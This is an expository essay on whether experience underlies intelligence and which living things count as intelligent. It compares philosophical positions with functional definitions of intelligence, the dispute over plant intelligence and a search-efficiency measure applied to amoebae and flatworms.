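# Whether experience is the basis of intelligence, and which living systems are intelligent

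## What is being claimed about experience, intelligence and life

Philosophers and biologists have long disagreed about which things in nature have minds. Some hold that the capacity for experience underlies intelligence, and that every living thing is intelligent to some degree. Others define intelligence by what a system can do, without reference to experience, and count fewer things, or different things, as intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* recounts that Thales, one of the first Greek philosophers, concluded that magnets have minds because they can move themselves. Much of the current literature still relies on this kind of inference, from what a thing does to what goes on inside it.

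A bacterium swimming towards sugar moves in a straight line, tumbles at random, then swims off in whatever direction it now faces. It holds its course while the sugar level rises and, when the level drops, tumbles until it finds a direction in which the level rises again. Biologists call this movement chemotaxis, and Thompson (2022) uses it in *Could All Life Be Sentient?* as a test case for the idea that all life feels.

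Whether this behaviour is intelligent is a separate question from whether it feels like anything to be the bacterium while it swims. Someone could answer yes to either question and no to the other, and the two call for different evidence. Watching the cell or tracing its chemistry bears directly on what it can do, but not on whether that activity comes with a feeling.

### The basic terms

A thing has experience if there is something it is like to be it, however simple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analytic philosophers use this definition, and they also call experience in this sense phenomenal consciousness. When someone touches a hot pan and jerks their hand back, the experience is the pain, not the movement, which a machine could copy. The definition doesn't require language or self-reflection, so a mouse can have experience without ever thinking about itself.

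Sentience is the capacity to feel, including to feel things as good or bad. A dog that suffers from a wasp sting is sentient. Confusingly, nineteenth-century physiologists sometimes wrote of a "sentient surface" when they meant only tissue that responds to a stimulus. Thompson sets that usage aside because responding is different from feeling. The older sense still appears in remarks from 1987 by the neurobiologist Francisco Varela, which Thompson quotes. Varela said that an amoeba shows sentience because it seeks some things and avoids others, but that it has no consciousness of pain or pleasure.

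Valence is the goodness or badness of a state for the system that is in it. Rising sugar is good for the bacterium because it helps keep the cell alive, and a biologist can establish this without knowing whether the cell feels anything. A child who tastes sugar also enjoys it, and that enjoyment is felt valence. Some writers apply the unfelt sense very widely. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026), which proposes one framework for all biological minds, describes shape-memory alloys as non-conscious but "valence-sensitive" because they respond differently to different stimuli in ways that resemble preference.

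Cognition is taking in, storing, processing and acting on information. A honeybee uses cognition when it learns a route between flowers and flies it again the next day. In *The cognitive cell*, Lyon (2015) takes a definition of this kind from the comparative psychologist Shettleworth, who framed it for animals, and extends it to microbes. Some theorists hold instead that cognition needs a brain, or inner representations of the outside world. By contrast, the biologist Humberto Maturana held that living is itself a process of cognition. Thompson reports Fulda's intermediate view that bacteria are genuine agents that adapt to their surroundings, but not full-fledged cognitive agents.

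Intelligence is the most contested word of the five. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* defines it as the ability to learn, solve problems and adapt behaviour on the basis of experience or of changes in the environment, and gives the example of an octopus that learns a task and uses tools. ("Experience" there means past encounters, which a system could have without feeling them.) Prentner (2025), in *Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation*, defines intelligence as goal-directed behavioural competence. The choice of definition matters for the bacterium, which reaches sugar by swimming and tumbling. This is a small goal-directed competence, so it meets Prentner's definition. It would not be enough under a definition that requires learning, because a cell could follow a sugar gradient in exactly the same way all its life. A definition of intelligence is functional if it depends only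 on what a system can achieve, regardless of what the system is made of or whether it feels anything.

### Four claims

Four different claims about experience, intelligence and life often travel together:

- **A.** Nothing is intelligent without experience.
- **B.** Experience explains intelligence.
- **C.** Every living thing is intelligent to some degree.
- **D.** Every living thing has experience.

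*Panpsychism and Panbiotism* (Carus, 1893) reprints a newspaper article in which the inventor Thomas Edison does not separate experience, intelligence and life. "All matter lives, and everything that lives possesses intelligence," Edison wrote. He added that the atom is conscious if man is conscious, and he asked why a carbon atom would take up one of 50,000 or more positions unless it wanted to.

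Every living thing could be intelligent to some degree (C) without every living thing having experience (D). Suppose biologists define intelligence as learning and problem-solving, and then find some of it in every organism, including bacteria. This would establish C but not D, because the finding would not be about feeling. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a similar distinction, though about cognition rather than intelligence. He grants that bacteria have minimal cognition but says, as quoted by Thompson, that "feeling just seems to not be part of the picture".

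Even if all living things have experience, they need not all be intelligent. An organism might feel a faint warmth but be unable to learn from it or act on it. Prentner suggests that a brain organoid, a small lump of neural tissue grown in a laboratory, might be conscious while "locked in" and relatively unintelligent, and contrasts it with a superintelligent machine that might be relatively unconscious. Integrated information theory also separates consciousness from intelligence, because it equates consciousness with how far a system's causal structure forms a single whole, regardless of what the system does. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, republished by The Wire, concludes from the theory that some experience may exist in all organisms, perhaps including *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, and may extend to physical systems that never evolved.

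However, A and C together imply D. If every living thing is intelligent to some degree, and nothing is intelligent without experience, then every living thing has experience. This inference is valid whatever "living" means, so anyone who rejects D must also reject A or C. For example, someone who thinks that intelligence needs experience, but that bacteria feel nothing, has to deny that bacteria are intelligent. The psychologist Arthur Reber and the biologist František Baluška reason in the same way from behaviour to sentience. They argue that cells are sentient because they behave flexibly, and that flexible behaviour cannot occur without sentience.

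The inference is valid only if its words keep the same meaning throughout. If, in C, "intelligent" covers any adaptive behaviour, while A seems plausible only for reasoning and insight, the two claims are about different things and nothing follows from combining them. The meaning of "sentient" can shift in the same way. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* states that all living organisms possess a degree of sentience, which sounds like D. But it also explains that at the basal levels of life the term refers to functional regulation, not phenomenally conscious experience, and on that reading the paper does not assert D. Its formal definition of sentience nevertheless includes "subjective experience", so someone who read only the definition could easily think the paper asserts D.

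People often confuse A with its converse, the claim that whatever has experience is intelligent. The converse would let someone infer C from D, but A does not. Carus found a similar mistake in the doctrine that atoms feel pleasure and pain, which the zoologist Ernst Haeckel had defended the year before. Carus accepted that sentient beings seek pleasure and avoid pain, but he denied that this justifies saying there is pleasure wherever there is attraction.

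B adds that experience explains intelligence. Under A alone, intelligence never occurs without experience, which could be true for several reasons. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, records one such reason among its respondents' arguments, that intelligence beyond a certain level suffices by default for consciousness. If that were so, experience would accompany every high intelligence without explaining it. Experience could also explain some intelligence without being necessary for all of it. On the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's account, as *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* summarises it, the simplest organisms regulated themselves without consciousness, and feelings evolved later as signals of how well the body was doing, which then guided behaviour. Feeling would then explain much of animal intelligence.

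A also has a stronger and a weaker version. It might be true because of what "intelligence" means, or it might only be a regularity in the world. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a report on how to assess consciousness in AI systems, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) call consciousness and intelligence "in principle orthogonal", which rules out the stronger version. They also argue that the features identified by theories of consciousness closely overlap with those required for general intelligence, so the two could still go together in practice.

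### The main positions

Most of the named positions in this debate are claims about where experience is found. They imply little about intelligence without a further premise.

| Position | In one line | Does intelligence need experience, or owe its existence to it? (A, B) | Is every living thing intelligent? (C) | Does every living thing have experience? (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panpsychism | Experience, or something close to it, is a basic feature of all matter | Left open | Left open | Its parts do; the whole organism may or may not |
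| Panexperientialism | Simple experience is everywhere, and consciousness is a rare and late form of it | Left open | Left open | Cells and animals do; whole plants do not |
| Biopsychism | All living things, and only living things, are sentient | Left open | Left open | Yes |
| Zoopsychism | Only animals, or only some animals, are sentient | Left open | Left open | No |
| Basal cognition | Cells and organisms without brains learn, remember and make decisions | Left open | Yes, or close to it | Left open |
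| Functionalism | What a system can do settles whether it is intelligent | Not part of the definition | Depends on what each organism can do | Left open |

The entry for panpsychism may surprise readers who take the word to mean that everything has a mind. Contemporary panpsychists generally make a weaker claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a panpsychist need not hold that a rock has a mind, only that its fundamental parts do. Likewise, an oak tree need not have an experience of its own even if every particle in it has experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* reports that most panpsychists in history held the stronger view that all things have minds. If everything has experience, then everything intelligent does too and A is true, but only in the trivial sense that nothing is intelligent without mass.

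The philosopher David Ray Griffin coined the term panexperientialism in the 1970s, and some encyclopedias use it for any view that makes experience basic and universal. More narrowly, it names the position of Alfred North Whitehead, who held that consciousness was a special development of experience. William Seager's *Whitehead and the Revival (?) of Panpsychism* suggests that Griffin may have preferred the new word to avoid confusion between experience and consciousness. Whitehead's followers attribute experience only to what they regard as genuine individuals, which include atoms, single cells and animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whole plants are excluded on one reading of some rather cryptic passages in Whitehead.

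Thompson, in *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience*, credits Haeckel with coining "biopsychism" in 1892 for a middle position between panpsychism, which Haeckel favoured, and zoopsychism. The full thesis is that all living things are sentient and nothing else is. The second claim bears on machines because, as Prentner points out, if only living things can be conscious, an artificial system would have to become alive to be conscious. Thompson drops that claim and examines only the claim that all organisms are sentient. He also argues that biopsychism and panpsychism are compatible, because one can hold that elementary feeling is everywhere but only organisms unify it into an individual that feels. As he describes them, biopsychists separate feeling sharply from cognition and work on the assumption that feeling is much more widespread. A biopsychist of that kind accepts D and does not need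 C.

Haeckel used "zoopsychism" for the view that only the higher animals have a "real" mental life. Thompson uses it more broadly, for the view that animals are the only sentient organisms. Which animals count as sentient then depends on the particular theory. A zoopsychist rejects D by definition, and so cannot hold both A and C.

Basal cognition is more a research programme than a doctrine about minds, and is associated above all with the biologist Michael Levin. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) summarises its thesis as the claim that non-neural biological systems at all scales are goal-directed and solve problems. This summary does not mention feeling, so researchers in the programme can agree about what cells can do and still disagree about whether cells have experience.

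"Functionalism" covers two theses, one about intelligence and one about experience. On intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, measure it by a system's expected performance across a very wide range of tasks, and a system that feels nothing could score as well as one that has experiences. On experience, *Futures with Digital Minds* describes computational functionalism as the view that some sort of computational state is necessary and sufficient for subjective experience. A biopsychist could accept Legg and Hutter's measure and still reject computational functionalism.

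## Functional definitions of intelligence and what each counts in

Functionalists define intelligence by what a system can do, but they disagree about which abilities it needs. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) cites a 1986 report in which two dozen prominent psychologists all defined intelligence somewhat differently, and a 2007 survey that drew on about 70 definitions. The five definitions that matter most for comparing cells, plants, animals and machines differ mainly in whether a system has to learn and how wide a range of problems it has to handle.

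### Five definitions

Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, attribute the oldest of the five definitions to the American psychologist William James, for whom intelligence was "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". Someone who wants water can open a fridge, ask a waiter, drink from a river or, if stranded on an island, light a fire to attract a passing ship.

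Pezzulo and Levin build on this definition. They define intelligence as flexible problem-solving, meaning the ability to solve a problem in many ways, including ways for which the system was never trained. They add scalability, the capacity to take on entirely new problems and pursue new goals. A "goal" here is a state that the system steers towards, so the system doesn't have to know that it has one. This lets them count groups of cells as problem-solvers. In a newt's kidney, for example, eight to ten cells normally form the ring around each tiny tube. When experimenters produced newts with extra copies of the genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them made up the same ring. When the cells were enormous, a single cell bent round on itself and left a channel in the middle. This produced the same tube by a different molecular mechanism.

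Pezzulo and Levin compare systems using a "cognitive light cone", which marks the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A bacterium's cone includes the sugar nearby, while a person's can include the stability of world food prices over the coming century.

The definition that biologists have applied to plants comes from D. Stenhouse's 1974 book *The Evolution of Intelligence*. Trewavas (2024), in *Plant intelligence dux*, quotes it as "adaptively variable behaviour during the lifetime of the individual". Behaviour is variable if it changes with circumstances, and adaptive if the change makes survival more likely. The last phrase rules out changes that natural selection makes over generations, such as a species of moth turning darker. Trewavas, a plant scientist at the University of Edinburgh, counts germination, growth and flowering as plant behaviour, so a plant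 that grows differently when water runs short meets the definition. It would meet it even if it learned nothing and responded to its hundredth drought exactly as it did to its first.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any system at all. They define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turn this into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. An agent's intelligence is its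 expected reward, added up over all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, a single number.
- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
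- V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousand times less.

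The weighting is a version of Occam's razor. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. Agents that expect simple patterns score well because simple environments receive the most weight in the sum. No one can calculate an agent's exact score, since no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter offer Υ as a definition that practical tests could approximate.

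Chollet thinks that definitions of this kind put too much emphasis on performance. A developer can "buy" any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With some subscripts left out, his formula is:

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p(C) \, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

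T is a task, and the scope is the set of tasks in question. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the measurer assigns to solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The score depends mainly on the fraction. GD, the generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the test differs so much from the training that neither the system's built-in knowledge nor the simplest rule that fits the training is enough. P stands for priors, or how much of the solution the system contained at the start, and E stands for experience. A system scores well if it solves unfamiliar problems with few priors and little experience.

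"Experience" in this formula means the relevant new information in the training data. Chollet measures it by how much each piece of data shortens the program that would take the system from its present state to a solution. Irrelevant data add nothing, and neither does repeating what the system has already absorbed. A spam filter gains experience in this sense when users mark messages as junk. Chollet's summary, that intelligence turns experience and priors into new skills, doesn't support the claim that nothing is intelligent without experience (claim A), because a learner that felt nothing would get the same score.

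*On the Measure of Intelligence* does not present its definition as the only valid one. A later commentary, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but questions whether the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it.

### Five cases

The definitions differ on which ordinary things count as intelligent. They can be compared using five examples: a thermostat that turns on a boiler whenever the room falls below 20 degrees, a bacterium that follows sugar by swimming and tumbling, a pea seedling, a dog, and a chess program that plays by rules and searches that its programmers wrote. Biologists have long studied how seedlings behave. In the 1870s, according to The New York Review of Books, Charles Darwin and his son Francis attached small squares of cardboard to the roots of peas and other seedlings to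 see how the roots responded.

| Case | Fixed end, variable means | Adaptive variation within a lifetime | Expected reward over all environments | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | Flexible problem-solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it has only one means | No, switching does nothing for its survival | Very low | Zero, it learns nothing | Bottom of the scale: a goal but no flexibility |
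| Bacterium | Borderline: its route varies but its rule does not | Yes | Low | About zero, unless it learns | Low: its goals are local and brief |
| Pea seedling | Yes: it can bend, lengthen or turn its leaves | Yes | Low | About zero, unless it learns | Low, but probably above the bacterium |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Highest of the five | Highest of the five | Highest of the five |
| Chess program | Yes, within chess | No, winning does nothing for its survival | Very low | Zero, its skill came from its programmers | Low: it is flexible in one game only |

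The proponents give some of these verdicts themselves. Trewavas counts bacteria and plants as intelligent, and Pezzulo and Levin place homeostatic systems, which hold some quantity near a set value, at the lowest level of their scale. The thermostat is the textbook example. Other entries apply the definitions to cases their proponents don't discuss, and a few could be argued either way. For example, James's wording doesn't settle whether a bacterium that tumbles at random until the sugar rises is trying one means after another or repeating a single means, random tumbling.

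The definitions differ most on the chess program. It pursues a fixed end, checkmate, and adjusts its moves to whatever the opponent does, so it meets James's definition more clearly than the bacterium does. Legg and Hutter nevertheless rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. Deep Blue scores very well in one fairly complex environment, which carries little weight in their measure, and does badly almost everywhere else. They add that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

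Chollet excludes the program for a different reason. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which is good evidence of a general ability to learn. The same inference fails for a program whose skill came from its programmers. In Chollet's terms, such a program is a product of intelligence and not itself intelligent. On his account, a learning algorithm that trains a chess-playing network from scratch could have some intelligence, but the network could not once it stops learning.

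The dog does well on all the tests, partly because they resemble the way people already train dogs. Legg and Hutter chose reward because trainers use it to show an animal what they want without language. They suggest that a person might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from the human senses.

### Degrees and thresholds

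James and Stenhouse both set a condition that a system either meets or fails. Stenhouse's threshold is low enough that probably every living thing meets it. The other three definitions put systems on a scale. Legg and Hutter use a single numerical scale that runs from an agent that acts at random to a theoretical agent that makes the best possible use of everything it has observed. Chollet also says that general intelligence is a spectrum, but on his scale a system that cannot learn stays at or near zero, however well it performs.

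The claim that every living thing is intelligent to some degree (claim C) means different things on different types of scale. On Legg and Hutter's measure it is true but nearly trivial, because some environments reward the agent whatever it does, so even an agent that chooses its actions at random scores above zero. On Chollet's measure it is a substantial claim, because it requires every living thing to learn, and an experiment could produce evidence against it.

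Pezzulo and Levin's continuum falls between the two. They give the light cone many dimensions, including spatial range, memory, foresight and variety of means, and these needn't increase together. A honeybee can pursue goals over a large area but may look only a short time ahead. Two organisms could therefore each rank higher on a different dimension, with no fact about which is more intelligent overall.

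### The dispute over plant intelligence

Trewavas has argued since the early 2000s that plants are intelligent, using Stenhouse's definition. In *Plant "intelligence" and the misuse of historical sources as evidence* (2024), the historian of science Sharon Kingsland and the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz argue that supporters of this idea misuse the writings of famous scientists, with a consistent pattern of distortion that includes erroneous and altered quotations. They add that even an accurate quotation from an eminent scientist is not evidence that plants are intelligent.

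Trewavas opened a chapter of his 2014 book with a quotation that he attributed to Charles Darwin and dated 1871: intelligence depends on "how efficient a species becomes at doing the things they need to survive". A 2020 paper he wrote with the philosopher Paco Calvo and others repeated the line and cited Darwin's *The Descent of Man*. The critics could not find it there. Calvo, Raja and Segundo-Ortin (2024), in *Don’t jump the gun quite yet*, concede the point and promise to stop using "the fake quote". Trewavas instead says that he meant 1881, the year of Darwin's book on earthworms, and that it is irrelevant to him whether Darwin wrote those exact words, because they summarise Darwin's view accurately.

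The disputed sentence is not a good summary of Darwin's view, even by Trewavas's own account of the earthworm book. Darwin watched worms drag leaves into their burrows and found that they pulled pointed leaves in by the tip about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. He got a similar result with paper triangles and concluded that worms have some degree of intelligence. His younger colleague George Romanes had suggested to him that one can safely infer intelligence only when an individual profits from its own experience. Darwin replied that worms would meet this test if they tried a leaf one way and then another until they succeeded. This test concerns what an individual does with its own past attempts, whereas the disputed sentence concerns how efficiently a species survives. Legg and Hutter remark in passing that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be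 the most intelligent life on earth.

In the same book, Darwin wrote that it is difficult to judge whether intelligence is at work, since "even plants might sometimes be thought to be thus directed", for example when displaced leaves turn their upper surfaces back to the light by a complicated movement and the shortest course. Trewavas takes this as Darwin including plants in his discussion of intelligence. Darwin did include them, but as an example of something that might look intelligent, to warn how hard the judgement is. He didn't say that they are intelligent. The philosopher Eduard von Hartmann was similarly guarded about the same leaf movement, writing that seeing so many means to one end makes a person "almost tempted" to believe in a hidden intelligence.

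Even if Kingsland and Taiz are right about all of these quotations, plants could still be intelligent, but whether they are depends heavily on the definition. If intelligence is adaptively variable behaviour within a lifetime, plants have it, because no botanist denies that they adjust their growth to light, water and gravity in ways that help them survive. If intelligence requires learning, those adjustments aren't enough to show it, and much depends on disputed experiments. Trewavas cites such experiments, but plants would meet his definition without them.

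He complains that Kingsland and Taiz never define intelligence, and that plant scientists who hear the word tend to think of human intelligence and IQ. He prefers the psychologist Anne Anastasi's description of intelligence as a quality of behaviour that consists in effectively meeting the demands of a changing environment. Calvo and colleagues also want to judge plants by their behaviour, but they ask for more than Stenhouse does. Their examples of behaviour that might count as intelligent are decision-making, memory, and flexible and anticipatory responses.

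In *Understanding otherness*, an editorial in the journal that published the exchange, Peter Nick (2025) credits Trewavas with at least defining intelligence. But he finds that the debate has moved on to terminology and history, with no new experiments designed to test whether plants are intelligent. He proposes that researchers agree on conditions that intelligence requires, such as learning from earlier experience, anticipating future challenges, or adjusting to complex and contradictory signals, and then design experiments that plants could fail. This would be an improvement, because it is hard to think of a healthy plant that could fail Stenhouse's definition as Trewavas uses it.

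### Too wide or too narrow

A critic could object that a pea plant bending towards a window and a thermostat turning on a boiler both detect a condition and respond to it in a fixed way. If the plant is intelligent, it is hard to see why the thermostat isn't.

James's definition separates the pea from the thermostat, because the pea has several means of reaching light and the thermostat has only one means of warming a room. But an engineer could build a controller that tries a heat pump, then a boiler, then the window blinds, and James's definition would include it. Stenhouse's definition excludes both devices because neither has its survival at stake. This has little to do with how clever their behaviour is. The same rule would exclude a robot with nothing at stake, even if it did everything a dog does. And if "adaptive" only means "useful", Stenhouse's definition includes the thermostat.

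Pezzulo and Levin can count the thermostat as intelligent, at the bottom of their scale. They want a definition that applies across living things and possibly machines "without becoming so broad as to lose explanatory power", and on their account the size and flexibility of a system's goals explain most of what it does. This seems a fair reply, but it means that calling a plant intelligent would no longer distinguish it from a thermostat. We would have to say how intelligent the plant is, and there is not yet an agreed way to measure this using the light cone. Chollet's definition handles the thermostat more cleanly, excluding it by requiring learning, but this also excludes any plant that does not learn.

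Trewavas makes the opposite objection. He writes that people see nature through "animal-tinted glasses" and so mistake the abilities of fast-moving animals, or of people who do well in IQ tests, for intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter have a similar worry about human bias, so they weight environments by complexity rather than by how much people care about them. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the length of the shortest program depends on which basic computer, or reference machine, runs it, and a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple choices of computer, but admit that they have no elegant solution.

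Chollet accepts and defends the human bias. He argues that no system is good at everything. People pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and effectively not at all in four. Any measure has to start from some set of tasks, and human tasks are the only ones researchers can currently assess meaningfully. He therefore calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary.

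That defence would not satisfy Trewavas, but Chollet's formula is less tied to human abilities than his own argument is. The scope and the values are inputs, so a botanist could replace the human tasks with ones that matter to a pea, such as finding water or getting out of the shade, and keep the rest of the formula. A pea would then score well if it got better at these tasks through its own past encounters with them, and close to zero if it did them well from the start. The formula would still exclude plants that cannot learn, but their exclusion would not depend on human tasks.

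## The case that all living things are intelligent to some degree

Biologists who think every living thing is intelligent to some degree usually start from what an organism has to do to stay alive, rather than from learning, as Chollet's measure does. Many of them work in basal cognition, the research programme on cells and organisms without brains. Pamela Lyon of the University of Adelaide coined the name in 2018, according to Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems*.

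### Cognition as meeting needs

Lyon defines cognition as the mechanisms an organism has for becoming familiar with its environment, valuing features of it and interacting with them productively "in order to meet existential needs" (quoted in Chis-Ciure and Levin, *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, 2025). The most basic of these needs are survival, growth and reproduction. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets this definition, since "valuing" something can mean treating it as good or bad without feeling anything.

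The definition doesn't require a brain, and researchers in the programme argue that the cellular mechanisms behind learning and decision-making are much older than neurons. A favourite example is the slime mould, a single cell that can grow as large as a rug. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers put a slime mould at one end of a maze and oat flakes at the other. The mould explored every path, then withdrew from the dead ends and settled along the shortest of four routes to the food.

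As a basis for the claim that every living thing is intelligent (claim C), Lyon's definition has the same problem as Stenhouse's. An organism could hardly fail to meet it, because anything that could not sense or respond to its surroundings would soon die. It is also a definition of cognition, and an organism could process information without being very good at solving problems. Claim C therefore depends mostly on evidence that cells and simple organisms do solve problems, and on some way of judging how well they do it.

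### Problems that cells solve

People readily notice intelligence in medium-sized things that move at medium speeds, such as dogs and crows. Levin thinks this makes them miss most intelligence. He argues that cells and tissues also solve problems, but in different "spaces".

A space here is a set of possible situations. For a dog looking for its bowl, each point in the space is a place in the house. For a cell, each point might be a pattern of gene activity, and the cell moves through the space by changing that pattern. In anatomical space, each point is a possible shape of the body, and a growing embryo follows a path from one shape to another. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* proposes that living things first solved problems in metabolism, and that evolution then reused the same strategies for physiology, gene activity and anatomy, long before animals used them to move quickly.

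Levin's experiments with frogs illustrate his view. When a tadpole becomes a frog, its eyes, nostrils and mouth all move to new positions. If each organ moved a fixed distance in a fixed direction, a tadpole with a wrongly arranged face would become a frog with a wrongly arranged face. Levin's team produced such tadpoles by disrupting the electrical signals in the embryos, but the organs took unusual routes and still ended up roughly where they belong in a frog. William James defined intelligence as reaching the same end by different means, and the tissue did this. It may have followed a fairly simple rule, such as moving until the signals from neighbouring tissue match, but James's definition doesn't exclude simple rules.

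Levin's other main subject is the planarian, a flatworm about a centimetre long that can regrow its whole body from a fragment. Planarians avoid rough surfaces. Levin trained some to cross a ridged dish for liver and trained others in smooth dishes, then cut off all their heads. Two weeks later the tails had grown new heads, and the worms trained in ridged dishes went for food on a rough surface sooner than the others. Some trace of the training must have survived outside the head. It may still have been in nerves, since the tail has them too. Scientific American reports that nobody yet knows where the worms store it.

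Levin's group most often uses the example of planarians placed in barium chloride. Barium blocks the channels that let potassium ions cross cell membranes, and the planarians lose their heads within days. They then grow new heads that tolerate barium. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* asks how the cells "know" which genes to adjust, since planarians are unlikely to have encountered barium often enough to evolve a response to it.

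### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin try to quantify this kind of problem-solving. They start from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in 1972 described human problem-solving as a search through a space of possible states. Someone solving a puzzle cannot try every sequence of moves because there are far too many, so intelligence consists largely in finding a solution without trying them all. Chis-Ciure and Levin extend this description to five parts and specify them for two organisms, the soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* and the planarian *Dugesia japonica*.

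| Part | Meaning | Amoeba following a chemical trail | Flatworm regrowing its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| States (S) | The situations the system can be in | About 500 patches of the cell's surface | Which cells are where, and the voltage along the body |
| Operators (O) | Moves from one state to another | Pushing out a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds or so | Cells dividing, migrating and specialising |
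| Constraints (C) | Moves that are physically impossible | Bulges that would tear the membrane | Signals that fix which end grows a head |
| Evaluation (E) | How good a state is for the system | Energy used per distance travelled | Difference from a normal worm's proportions |
| Horizon (H) | How many steps ahead the system looks | About 1 | About 22,000 |

The horizons are educated guesses, as Chis-Ciure and Levin say. They get the flatworm's figure of about 22,000 steps by dividing six hours, the length of one phase in the life of its stem cells, into one-second steps. This doesn't show that the worm plans anything that many steps ahead, and ten-second steps would have given about 2,200.

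They then define a system's intelligence in a given problem space as its search efficiency, K:

$$K = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\tau_{blind}}{\tau_{agent}}\right)$$

Here τ (tau) with the subscript "blind" is the average amount of a resource needed to reach the goal by moving at random, and τ with the subscript "agent" is the average amount the organism needs. The resource could be energy, although both worked examples use time. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0. One that uses a tenth as much as a random search has a K of 1, and one that uses a thousandth as much has a K of 3.

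Like Chollet's measure, K takes no account of feeling. Chis-Ciure and Levin say they make no claims about consciousness, except that people should take seriously the possibility that it exists outside brains, to whatever extent it accompanies features that other tissues share. Their argument therefore supports only claim C. They don't assume that intelligence needs experience (claim A) or that experience explains it (claim B), and a high K wouldn't show that an organism has any experience (claim D).

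**The amoeba.** An amoeba follows a trail of cyclic AMP, a signalling chemical, to food about ten cell lengths away.

1. The distance is 100 micrometres, and the amoeba covers it in about 100 seconds.
2. An amoeba with no trail to follow wanders. Biologists measure how quickly it spreads out by a motility coefficient, here 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute.
3. The time for a wandering cell to cover a distance is roughly the distance squared divided by this coefficient. That is 10,000 ÷ 40 = 250 minutes at the fast end and 10,000 ÷ 30 = 333 minutes at the slow end, or about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds.
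4. Dividing by 100 seconds gives a ratio of 150 to 200.
5. The base-10 logarithm of that ratio is 2.18 to 2.30, so K is about 2.2.

Chis-Ciure and Levin note that another common formula for random walks would halve the wandering time and lower K to between 1.88 and 2. The 100-second figure is also questionable. If the amoeba advances by one 3-micrometre bulge every 15 seconds, as their own description suggests, it would take about 500 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, and K would be about 1.5. On any of these figures, the amoeba still does far better than chance.

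In a 2019 experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues, about 83 per cent of flatworms lost their heads within 72 hours of entering barium chloride, and they had grown complete, barium-tolerant heads by day 37.

1. About 2,700 of the worm's gene transcripts, or 2 per cent, were more active or less active in the new heads. Suppose that tolerance depends on changing exactly the right ten.
2. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten genes out of 2,700.
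3. Only the worm's stem cells can readily change their gene activity in this way. A headless worm has about 100,000 of them, and each divides about every 30 hours. If every stem cell tried a new combination at each division, the worm would need 5.6 × 10²² rounds to get through them all.
4. At 30 hours a round, this takes about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, or 190 billion billion years.
5. The worm took 37 days, which is 3.2 million seconds. The ratio is about 2 × 10²¹, so K is about 21.

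Chis-Ciure and Levin regard 21 as a minimum because they let the random search start from the 2,700 genes that respond to barium, rather than all 138,000 or so, and gave every stem cell its own attempts.

### Would a marble score above zero?

A marble released at the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom. If the rim is 100 small steps from the bottom, a marble that rolls straight down takes 100 steps. A marble that moved at random, one step in or out each time, would need about 100 × 100 = 10,000 steps. The ratio is 100, so K is 2, almost the same as the amoeba's score.

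Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that a marble has no problem to solve. In their framework, the evaluation of states reflects a system's own goals or what it needs to remain viable, and it makes no difference to the marble where it ends up. This is a reasonable way to exclude the marble, but it requires someone to decide that a system has goals before calculating K. K provides no evidence of goals, because it measures how efficiently something reaches an end state, whether or not it does so intelligently.

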